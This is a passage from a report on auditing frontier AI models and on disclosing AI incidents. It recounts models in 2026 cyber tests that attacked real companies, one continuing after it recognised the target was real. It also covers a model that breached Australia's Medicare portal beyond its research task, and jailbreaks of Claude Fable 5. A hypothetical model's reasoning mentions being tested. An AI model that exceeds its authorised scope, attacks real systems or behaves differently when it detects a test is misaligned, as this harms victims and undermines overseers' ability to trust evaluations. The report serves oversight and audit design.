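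In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website address matched the fictional target's name. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

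Anthropic regards all this as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is mostly fair, since the models had orders to attack and false information about where they were. But Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, and Anthropic concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal.

An auditor who read 59 transcripts at random would almost certainly have missed the problem. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so the chance of finding one was about 1 in 400. An auditor who tested the control would have done much better, by tracing a single test from start to finish, asking who had confirmed that the machines were offline, and then trying the connection. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have found the fault sooner by checking every route to the internet beforehand or by monitoring the logs as the tests ran.

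Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, once by guessing a password and twice by using login details it found in public online records. Irregular told Google at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and Google made sure the companies knew. Google did not tell the public until The Wall Street Journal reported the case in September. By then, it was one of the few major developers that had not disclosed such a lapse, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

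Google argued that it didn't need to disclose the incidents because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped each time. If so, Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7, but it stopped only after it had gained access. If an official had asked Google in August whether its test environments were secure, the official would have needed the incident log to judge the answer.

Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Meta had already disclosed a similar incident. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Meta said its model had not escaped from a secure test environment or carried out an advanced attack. The same could be said of the Claude models, which used an open connection and basic techniques, so Meta's statement does not establish how much harm its model did.

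Irregular told ETV Bharat that it had fixed all the known issues on its side. A contract or test plan that made one party responsible for proving the machines were offline might have prevented the problem. The cases also show why auditors should ask which suppliers several developers share, since one supplier's mistake can recur at all of them. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, and an auditor would want to know whether the company's first search should have found it.

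### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research spending on medicines using published figures. The model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

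Early on 19 June, Australian time, the model tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, and then broke into the Medicare portal. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of past training and tests. They reported it at least four weeks later, on 10 September, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency's staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

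An auditor who read OpenAI's incident log in late August would have seen a breach of a government system with no date entered for notifying the victim. The auditor might also have found the failed attempt on the other agency. A monitor that raised an alarm over that attempt might have stopped the model before it reached Medicare.

OpenAI's accounts of the breach also differ. In the September email, its staff wrote that they had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys. The company's later statement, most of which is reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between. To check, an auditor would compare what the investigators had found by each date with what the company told Australia.

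OpenAI apologised for the breaches and its handling of them in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and he agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so looked for technical contacts. Messages from August could confirm both explanations, or show that somebody had argued for telling Australia sooner.

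| Case | Breach | Developer found out | Those affected told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July; one of three not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July |
| Gemini | May | End of July | By 18 September | 18 September |
| OpenAI model, Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |

Anthropic took days to report its incidents, while OpenAI took weeks. But all of the developers had taken between one and three months to detect the breaches. Officials who ask only how quickly a company reports its incidents will miss that delay.

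Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and notifies victims even when it doesn't have all the facts. He pointed out that the company had informed New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours. The new procedure is well designed, and it worked in that case. To judge its operating effectiveness, an auditor would need to see how it performed in every incident over several months.

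The incident log was also incomplete. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents and was searching about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. Its review went back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government sites. An official should ask each company which periods and systems its search covered and how many already known incidents the search found.

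### When a developer is accused of breaking its own rules

In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and therefore California's SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as its first with "High" cyber capability. The group argued that the framework required extra safeguards at that level against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developers, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

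OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Its indirect tests had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal safety advisers had agreed.

OpenAI's reading is plausible, but the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged the evidence. The dispute is about what the framework required, so outsiders can't settle it by testing the model. The advisers' dated minutes would be more useful, because they could show whether OpenAI adopted its reading before or after it knew that the model might count as "High", and whether any adviser objected.

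Another dispute concerned OpenAI's disclosure of an attack on a wiki by a swarm of its agents, which the company confirmed only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff, but the employees' complaint was about executives. The company also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

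The lack of a standard may explain why OpenAI did not publicly disclose the incident, but it would not excuse silencing employees. An auditor could investigate whether that happened by requesting internal messages about the wiki and interviewing staff who worked on the case, without their managers present. If OpenAI refused either request, the auditor should disclose the refusal to readers.

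## What the audit's conclusion may and may not say

Most people who rely on an audit will read only its conclusion, and perhaps only one sentence of it on a briefing slide. Accountants use the term *expectation gap* for the difference between what the public believes an audit establishes and what auditors do. Many investors, for instance, wrongly assume that a clean opinion rules out fraud or guarantees that the company will survive.

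In *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993), Brenda Porter measured the gap in New Zealand between what the public expected of auditors and what it thought they did. She attributed about a third of the gap to expectations that no auditor could reasonably meet, and half to duties that the public could reasonably expect but professional standards did not impose. The other 16 per cent came from existing duties that the public thought auditors performed badly. Careful wording of an audit's conclusion can correct unreasonable expectations, but it can't make up for weak standards, and AI auditors have hardly any agreed standards yet.

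### What a sound conclusion contains

A reader should be able to find all of the following in the conclusion or directly beside it:

- the claims tested, word for word, with the version of the model and the period covered;
- the criteria, with their dates and who wrote them;
- the assurance level, and what the auditor took on trust;
- any access that the developer refused, with its reason;
- the exceptions, meaning every case in which the evidence contradicted a claim, including those the developer has since corrected;
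- any dissent, from the audit team or from the developer;
- the validity conditions, which are the facts that must stay true for the conclusion to keep holding;
- an expiry date.

Brundage and colleagues ask for most of these. They also want the auditor to explain its reasoning well enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps. The developer may correct factual errors and object to findings, and the final record should include its objections where appropriate, with the auditor's answers. A developer that thinks a test was unfair can then say so without having to persuade the auditor to soften the finding.

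An audit's conclusion can be ambiguous even when its writers have thought about the wording. In one of Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions, an auditor reports that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can "reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The auditor states the duration and type of access, but the conclusion might also fit a model that helps one time in ten, or only with well-known attacks. Readers would need to know what success rate the auditor would have called reliable.

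### When a conclusion lapses

Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days. They want auditors to examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, to review releases and serious incidents as they happen, and to use automated tools to monitor settings and behaviour continuously. If an important assumption fails, the certificate should automatically become invalid.

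The table applies this to the four claims about the invented Model A.

| Event | What the auditor should withdraw | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Claims 1, 2 and 3 | The finding on claim 4, for the months audited |
| New tool, such as access to email | Claim 3; also claim 1 if the tool could help with laboratory planning | Claim 2, if the filter also reads what the tool returns |
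| Changed filter or filter setting | Claim 2 | Claim 1, which testers checked with the safeguards off |
| Serious incident | The claim that the incident contradicts, and the others until the auditor knows the cause | Nothing, until that review |
| Better elicitation method | Claim 1 | Claims 2 and 4 |
| Revised safety framework | Claims 1 and 4 as statements about the current rules | Both, as statements about the old rules |

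Nobody has settled how much a model must change before an audit's conclusion no longer applies to it. Illinois will require a new transparency report when a developer "substantially" modifies a model, but the Act does not define the word, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Audits would quickly go out of date if every adjustment voided them, but a developer that could decide which adjustments mattered would have a reason to find that few did.

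The auditor and the developer can agree on a quick repeat test before the audit ends. For example, after any change to Model A's filter, the auditor could send 1,000 fresh prohibited requests. If 18 or more got through, that would be enough to refute claim 2, and the auditor would suspend the conclusion on it.

### Two conclusions about Model A

Both of the drafts below are invented, and both describe the same evidence. The developer would probably prefer this one:

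> "After a comprehensive independent audit, we certify that Model A is safe. It cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. Its filter stops 99.4 per cent of dangerous requests. The model does not exceed its authority as an agent, and its developer reviews internal deployments as the developer's safety framework requires."

The evidence supports something closer to this:

> "We examined version 1.0 of Model A for six weeks and give limited assurance (AAL-1) on four claims. Claim 1, on biological weapons, is supported for the methods we tried. With its safeguards off, the model answered 104 of 200 questions correctly, or 52 per cent (95 per cent interval: 45 to 59), and the developer had set a threshold of 60 per cent beforehand. One member of our team would have given no conclusion on this claim, because scores were still rising when testing stopped. Claim 2, on the filter, is not established.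 Six of 1,000 prohibited requests got through, so the true failure rate may exceed 1 per cent. All six were among the 200 disguised requests, and for those the claim is false. The developer considers our disguised requests unrealistic. On claim 3, which concerns authorised scope, we found no breach in 400 test runs, but in 160 of them the model's reasoning mentioned a test. We cannot estimate how often the model would exceed its permissions when customers use it. Claim 4, on internal reviews, is false. All 59 deployments that we sampled from the developer's list of 500 had timely reviews, but we found 50 more deployments in computing records that are missing from the list, and the developer could not show us a review of any of them. The developer refused us access to the model's internals, citing trade secrets. Our conclusions on claims 1 to 3 lapse after three months, or sooner if the developer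 changes the model, its tools or its filter, or has a serious incident. We did not assess whether the thresholds are strict enough or whether the remaining risk is acceptable."

| Wording in the first draft | Why the evidence does not support it |
|---|---|
| "comprehensive" | The auditor had six weeks and could not see the model's internals |
| "certify" | The word suggests a guarantee, and the auditor took much on trust |
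| "safe" | Nobody tested for cyberattacks, fraud or harm to vulnerable users |
| "cannot help anyone" | The model scored below a threshold on one set of questions, and harder elicitation might raise the score |
| "stops 99.4 per cent" | This is the result for one mix of crude and disguised requests, without its margin of error |
| "does not exceed its authority" | The auditor saw no breach in tests, many of which the model recognised |
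| "reviews internal deployments" | At least 50 of 550 deployments had no review that the developer could produce |

The first draft also omits the dissent, the refusal, the version and the expiry date, so a reader could apply it to any later version of Model A. Officials who need one sentence for a slide could write: "An auditor found one of four claims false and one unproven, and supported the other two only under test conditions; the findings on the model expire in three months."

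### Complying with the rules

The Illinois auditor must state whether a developer has "substantially complied", and auditors could disagree about what that means. At most 500 of Model A's 550 internal deployments, or 91 per cent, were reviewed. One auditor might call that substantial compliance, while another might not, because the unreviewed deployments include the three in which Model A can change the company's training code. The Act does not favour either reading.

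Auditors should not present a compliance result as a verdict on safety, because even perfect compliance would not show that the company's rules were strict enough. Defenders of compliance audits still have a good reason to hold them. They argue that an auditor who went beyond the written rules would be applying a private standard that no voter approved and that the company could not have known in advance. If a published framework is too lax, critics can attack it openly and legislators can tighten it. An auditor who also compares the company with the best practice in its industry, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, should give that opinion separately, so that a good result on one assessment cannot hide a failure on the other.

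#### Graded opinions on large platforms

The European Union already uses a more exact system than "substantial compliance". Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the overall opinion is not positive, the company has a month after receiving the auditor's recommendations to adopt a written plan. It must state what it will change, and if it declines a recommendation, it must justify that and set out an alternative.

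The first reports came out in late 2024. They identified which duties a platform had failed and led to written commitments to correct the faults. The overall grade is less useful, because a platform with one small failure receives the same "negative" as one with twenty.

The Act also requires measures against systemic risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", so auditors have to judge adequacy as well as compliance. They have found this difficult without an agreed way to measure effectiveness. Some gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, often the ones the public cared about most.

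The audits have not yet replaced official investigation. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from proceedings it had opened two years earlier, before any of these audit reports existed. The audits may have led to the correction of many problems that never became cases, but published evidence does not show how much safer they have made users.

#### When companies decide whether the rule applies

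An audit rule can also fail because companies decide it does not cover them. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates. An independent auditor must check each tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. But the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does.

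*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law and how many had decided, rightly or wrongly, that it did not apply to them, and the city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

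Frontier developers make similar decisions about themselves when they count their training computation, define an internal deployment or judge that a modification was not substantial. Illinois will publish a list of the companies that file disclosure statements, but a company that considers itself exempt won't appear on it. A state could require any developer near the size limits that considers itself exempt to file a signed statement giving its reasons. A developer near the limits that filed neither statement would then have missed a required filing.

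### Finding nothing

An auditor may find no dangerous behaviour because the model is safe or because the search was poor. Developers can fairly reply that finding nothing in a thorough search is evidence of safety, and that critics who deny this would never accept any evidence.

How strong the evidence is depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that Model A has a certain serious flaw, and the auditor's methods would find such a flaw 80 per cent of the time. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls to

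(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 4.8 per cent.

If the methods would find the flaw 20 per cent of the time, the chance that it is present falls only to 16.7 per cent, but the auditor would write "we found no evidence" in both cases.

An auditor can sometimes measure this detection rate by planting faults. For example, a colleague could insert 20 fake breaches into Model A's agent logs before the search begins. If the searchers find 16, they have some evidence that they would catch most breaches of that kind. Nobody knows how to plant a realistic example of every danger, so for the dangers that can't be tested this way, the auditor can only describe the search and name what it would probably have missed.

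### Relying on an earlier version

Developers argue that they should not have to repeat the full audit for each model, because successive versions share much of their training, their safeguards and the people who run them. A full audit each time would be expensive and might delay a version that is safer than the one it replaces.

Aviation regulators accept a similar argument, and their experience shows its danger. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 by amending its 1967 certificate for the 737. The software that contributed to both MAX crashes was new to the 737. AI models can change more abruptly than aircraft. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

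An auditor can reasonably carry over findings about matters such as who may copy the weights, after confirming that they have not changed. Findings about what the model can do, or tends to do, need new tests. Otherwise, an annual audit could describe a model that customers no longer use. Between June and December 2026, for example, OpenAI's leading model went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and then to GPT-6.2 Astra.

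### Deciding how much risk to accept

An auditor can measure how many prohibited requests get through Model A's filter, but no test can determine how many are acceptable. That depends on how people value the model's benefits, who would suffer the harm, and whether those people had any say.

Britain's experience with nuclear power suggests that the public can help decide how much risk is acceptable while experts assess whether a plant meets the limit, although some developers would argue that the public lacks the knowledge and that politicians would decide according to the latest scandal. After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, its chairman recommended that the safety regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The regulator did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988) and invited comment. It proposed that no member of the public should face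 a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year from a large industrial plant, and treated 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Engineers then had to show how a plant's risk compared with these figures, which anyone could read and dispute.

Brundage and colleagues mention proposals for governments to set a maximum level of risk from AI and for private bodies to find efficient ways to stay below it. Such a limit works only if someone can estimate the risk, and developers disagree about whether anyone can.

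### Should an audit state the probability of a catastrophe?

In October 2026, AI developers disagreed before the New York City Council about quantifying risk. According to the newspaper ABC Color, Anthropic's Logan Graham said his company had worked for four years on quantifying risks and publishes reports on how likely it considers certain threats. Google's Alice Friend said the science is not yet rigorous enough to give precise probabilities for certain catastrophic risks. Meta's Shane Cahill, asked about quantifying risk, said he did not want to be imprecise.

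Graham and Friend may disagree less than they seemed to. Friend objected to precise figures, and Anthropic's August Risk Report states many likelihoods in words such as "unlikely".

The main argument for numbers is that people can agree on a word while disagreeing about the odds. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had led the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent (*Words of Estimative Probability*, 1964). An audit committee that signs off a "low" risk of catastrophe could be just as divided without knowing it.

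Opponents can point to the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), in which American researchers calculated the chance of a nuclear meltdown from the failure rates of valves, pumps and other parts. A review group concluded in 1978 that it could not tell whether the result was too high or too low, but that the margins of error were certainly too narrow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. AI developers have far less data on failures than reactor engineers had. Still, the study's calculations were more useful for finding weak points than for producing a total, and it had drawn attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, both of which played a part in the accident.

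Multiplying several uncertain probabilities produces a total that is even more uncertain. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and experts put the probability of each, given the ones before it, between 1 and 10 per cent. The probability of all three is then between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. By the British figures for an individual's risk, the first would be broadly acceptable and the second intolerable. A slide that gave only "1 in 30,000", roughly the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, would hide the fact that the estimates are consistent with either.

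An auditor should not present a probability of catastrophe as a finding. If the developer has estimated one, the auditor can report it as the developer's estimate, with its range and the assumption that affects it most. Officials can also ask the developer to forecast events common enough to check, such as whether outsiders will find a serious jailbreak within 90 days of release. If a developer gave each of 40 such events a 10 per cent chance and 15 of them happened, its estimates of rarer events would deserve little trust.

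### Legal protection for developers that pass

California considered giving audited AI developers a legal defence against injury claims, but decided against it. The original bill, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes it, would have let private bodies chosen by the Attorney General certify AI models. If a model was certified at the time of an injury, its developer could have used the certificate as an *affirmative defence*, which would defeat a claim for personal injury or property damage unless the claim was for intentional misconduct.

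Fathom, which sponsored the bill, argued that the measure would align companies' legal and business interests with safety, according to the Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis of January 2026. Fathom said companies would have a reason to meet a standard stricter than the law requires, and that the certifying bodies could update that standard faster than a legislature could. Without a reward, careful developers pay for audits that careless ones skip.

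The committee's staff objected that immunity removes a company's incentive to take care and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. They also criticized the plan for certifiers because each applicant would audit its own independence, the Attorney General could not modify an applicant's plan, and Fathom itself hoped to become a certifier. The state's Chamber of Commerce and its consumer attorneys both opposed the bill.

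The enacted law contains no such defence. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone audited it to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text on GovBuddy. This wording applies whether or not the audit's result was favourable, so an injured person might use a bad audit as readily as a company would use a good one. The law also provides that failing to meet such a standard does not by itself create liability.

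California's compromise suits the present state of auditing. At the two assurance levels now achievable, an auditor would probably miss deliberate deception, so a complete defence would most benefit a company that hid something well. Industry groups have themselves called the field "virtually non-existent", in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Brundage and colleagues think a liability shield is most justified when people knowingly misuse a model in ways that even best practice could not plausibly prevent. They warn that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

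Auditors may need legal protection. A small firm that publishes an honest but damaging finding could be sued by a client many times its size, and might avoid auditing the riskiest models for that reason. Brundage and colleagues propose a limited safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, drafted so that a victim can always sue the developer, the auditor or both.

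### Permission to release a model

In a June 2026 essay that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that regulators should treat frontier models like aircraft. He proposed mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. California's SB 813 sets no such condition on release.

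At the New York hearing, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked four companies to promise under oath not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the companies had not chosen. ABC Color reports that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that the company would not release models it did not consider safe, and that it had delayed releases before. Her answer left the decision with OpenAI, which Menin was trying to change.

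A binding test would at least prevent a company from overruling an unwelcome result under commercial pressure. But some results, like the one for Model A's filter, neither confirm nor refute the claim being tested. Model A would then stay unreleased if the developer had to prove that the filter meets the standard, but would go on sale if the government had to prove that it does not. Lawmakers should decide who bears the burden of proof before the tests begin, because an auditor who decides it afterwards is in effect deciding whether to release the model. A bar on release would also not restrict internal deployment unless the law covered it separately.

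### What to publish and what to redact

In Brundage and colleagues' plan, the auditor would confirm that the public summary is fair, and government bodies that did not receive the full report could get a lightly redacted copy. Similarly, the Digital Services Act lets platforms remove confidential passages from the published report, but they must send regulators the full text and their reasons for the removals. Illinois lets the developer redact the state's copy as well as the public one.

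Generous redaction is most justified where details would help an attacker. A report on Model A should not reproduce the six requests that got past its filter, the biology questions or the layout of the systems that hold its weights. Trade secrets can also justify some omissions, because companies might otherwise refuse auditors the access they need.

Few of the reasons for keeping audit details secret apply to the conclusion. The version, claims, criteria, assurance level, number of exceptions, refusals of access and expiry date would rarely help anyone attack a model. Attackers can learn by trying that repeated disguised requests sometimes succeed, but customers and officials usually can't. This weakens the objection a developer might make that publishing a 3 per cent failure rate for such requests would encourage attackers to persist.

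Small deletions can also seriously mislead readers. If the developer removed only the sentence about the 160 runs in which Model A's reasoning mentioned a test, readers would see a clean record in 400 runs and trust it much more than they should. In a framework that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators publish their view on whether each developer's redactions were appropriate and material. If the same were done for audit reports, the auditor could warn readers that a deletion had changed the meaning without revealing the deleted text.

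## What officials can verify in a single meeting

Officials may get only one meeting with a developer before it releases a model. In a two-hour meeting, they can fully check a few claims and spot-check a few others. For the rest, they can only get the developer's answer in writing. They should sort their questions before they arrive, because a skilled presenter can fill the time with claims that nobody in the room can check.

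### What officials can check in the room

Some matters need only documents, simple comparisons and the right people at the table.

| Matter | How to check it | Why a meeting is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote and signed the report | Ask the lead auditor to confirm the signature and name any passage that the developer drafted | The person who knows is present |
| What access the developer refused | Compare the auditor's written requests with the replies | Requests and refusals leave a record |
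| Whether the tested version is the one being released | Compare the auditor's record of the model file and filter settings with the developer's release record | Any difference shows up at once |
| Whether figures agree across documents | Lay the slides, system card and audit report side by side | It takes only reading and arithmetic |
| Whether the auditor says the same with the developer absent | Ask the same question twice, once after the developer's staff have left | The officials control who is in the room |

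To compare the audited and released versions, the auditor can compute a *cryptographic hash* of the model file during the audit, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. If the release record lists the same hash, the audited file and the file described in the record are almost certainly identical. The hash does not cover the filter, the model's instructions or its tools, so officials also need a dated list of those settings. Because the developer's staff supply the release record, a match shows only that the records agree, and a dishonest company could still sell a different model.

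The day before the meeting, an assistant with no technical training could compare the invented developer's slide with the audit report. The slide omits the filter's results on disguised requests and the 50 unreviewed deployments.

An auditor's contract may forbid them from speaking freely, even in private. Officials should ask the developer to waive that restriction in writing before the meeting, and record any refusal. An auditor who wants to be hired again may still hold back after a waiver, so if they say the same things in private as in public, that is only modest evidence that they are being fully open.

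### What a live rerun or a random draw can add

Officials can partly check a test result by having the auditor repeat part of the test in front of them. The auditor could resend the six requests that got past Model A's filter, hiding the text so that nobody in the room learns how they worked. If the filter now blocks all six, the developer has probably changed it since the audit, and the finding on claim 2 has lapsed.

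A rerun with new requests is less informative than it looks. If the filter lets through 3 per cent of disguised requests, it has about a 54 per cent chance of blocking 20 of them in a row. The developer would probably get a perfect score in front of the officials even though its claim is false for disguised requests.

A random sample of records has the same limitation. If 5 per cent of a company's records are faulty, a sample of ten will contain no faulty records about 60 per cent of the time. Ten clean records are strong evidence against half the records being faulty, but very weak evidence against 5 per cent being faulty.

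For Model A, officials should draw their sample from the computing records, because the developer's list leaves out 50 deployments. A random sample of ten from all 550 would have about a 62 per cent chance of including at least one of the 50.

Officials should choose the record numbers themselves during the meeting and ask to see the files before it ends. A developer given a week to produce a review could write it during that week.

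### What no meeting can settle

Officials cannot establish in a meeting that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Even months of testing can only make its absence seem more or less likely, and another two hours add little evidence.

Officials also cannot verify how the model behaves over time. They see it for an afternoon on prepared tasks, while customers will use it for months in ways that nobody planned. Nor can they verify that the company applies its controls consistently, because a reviewer who is careful on the day of the visit may rush every review at the end of the quarter.

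Officials cannot tell in a single meeting whether the developer has disclosed everything. They can notice that a document is missing only if something they read or hear refers to it. It is worth asking "Is there anything else we should know?", but the value of the answer depends on the honesty and knowledge of the person who gives it.

For these matters officials can ask for a signed statement instead. Financial auditors routinely get one from a client's managers, who confirm in writing that they have handed over all the relevant records. A developer's chief executive could sign a similar statement about test results and incidents. Having to sign gives the executive a reason to ask the staff first, though the statement could still be false. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency can be a crime even when the speaker is not under oath.

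### Demonstrations

Developers and their critics both like to show officials a model at work. A demonstration is easier to follow than a table of results, and viewers tend to remember it longer. But the presenters choose the example, and officials rarely learn how many attempts preceded it or how a different tool would have handled the same request.

In April 2026, a presenter at a briefing on jailbroken AI models showed members of the House Homeland Security Committee how these models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Representative August Pfluger said that what he saw after "a short amount of time typing in questions" was very scary. Representative Andy Ogles was struck by how much of it was "readily off the shelf", and said Congress was "light years behind".

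The members had good reason to take the demonstration seriously, since one dangerous answer is enough to show that a tool can give one. But such a demonstration doesn't show how often the tool would do so, whether the answer would work, or whether an ordinary web search would have produced the same information. Results from jailbroken models also don't show how well a developer's safeguards would have stopped an ordinary user. A member who wanted to draft a law would need to know these things, and could have asked about some of them during the meeting.

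Officials can verify even less from a reassuring demonstration. In July 2015 Joe Biden, then US vice president, toured a Theranos laboratory in Newark, California. The company claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. According to *Bad Blood* (2018), by the journalist John Carreyrou, Theranos's managers had staff clear a room, repaint it and fill it with rows of the company's own devices. They showed Biden this room instead of the laboratory where staff tested patients' blood, largely on other manufacturers' machines. Biden praised it as "the laboratory of the future".

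Federal inspectors went to the same site that autumn and examined the laboratory's records and procedures. They found failings so serious that in January 2016 their agency declared an immediate danger to patients' health. Theranos later voided two years of results from its own testing device, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

The inspectors had more time than Biden and legal powers that he lacked on a tour, but they also looked at different things. A visitor with ten minutes could have asked which machines had tested a patient's blood that morning, and then asked to see the log. Officials watching a demonstration of an AI model can choose the task themselves, ask how many attempts failed before the one on screen, and have someone give the same task to a rival model.

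### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a commercial AI model off the market because of reports that someone had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence.

#### Testing before the release

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. It says none of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, cites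 people close to the matter who said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved it for launch days before its release.

The executive order signed a week before the launch gave no agency the power to approve models. An official who hears that the government "approved" a model should therefore ask which office approved it, under what rule, and whether that office tested the safeguards or only the model's abilities.

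#### Amazon's report and the order of 12 June

Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the company told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on another subject. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

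Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate its warning. Its researchers' reason for testing Fable is less clear, but they may have been responding to a government request (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

The administration and Anthropic describe 12 June differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that officials then reluctantly imposed export controls. Other officials told reporters they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company showed a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

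According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat that the caller did not explain. The Commerce Department's written order arrived at 5.21 pm, and Anthropic says it also lacked specific details. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had cut off everyone.

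The accounts agree that officials wanted the model withdrawn and that Anthropic argued. They conflict on how much officials explained and when. Dated notes of the calls could resolve much of this, but neither side has published any.

#### What the bypass made possible

The government said the bypass gave users Mythos-level capabilities, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic said the bypass exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says it later gave the same tasks to other models, and that several less capable models found the same flaws and every model it tested could reproduce the single piece of attack code in Amazon's report.

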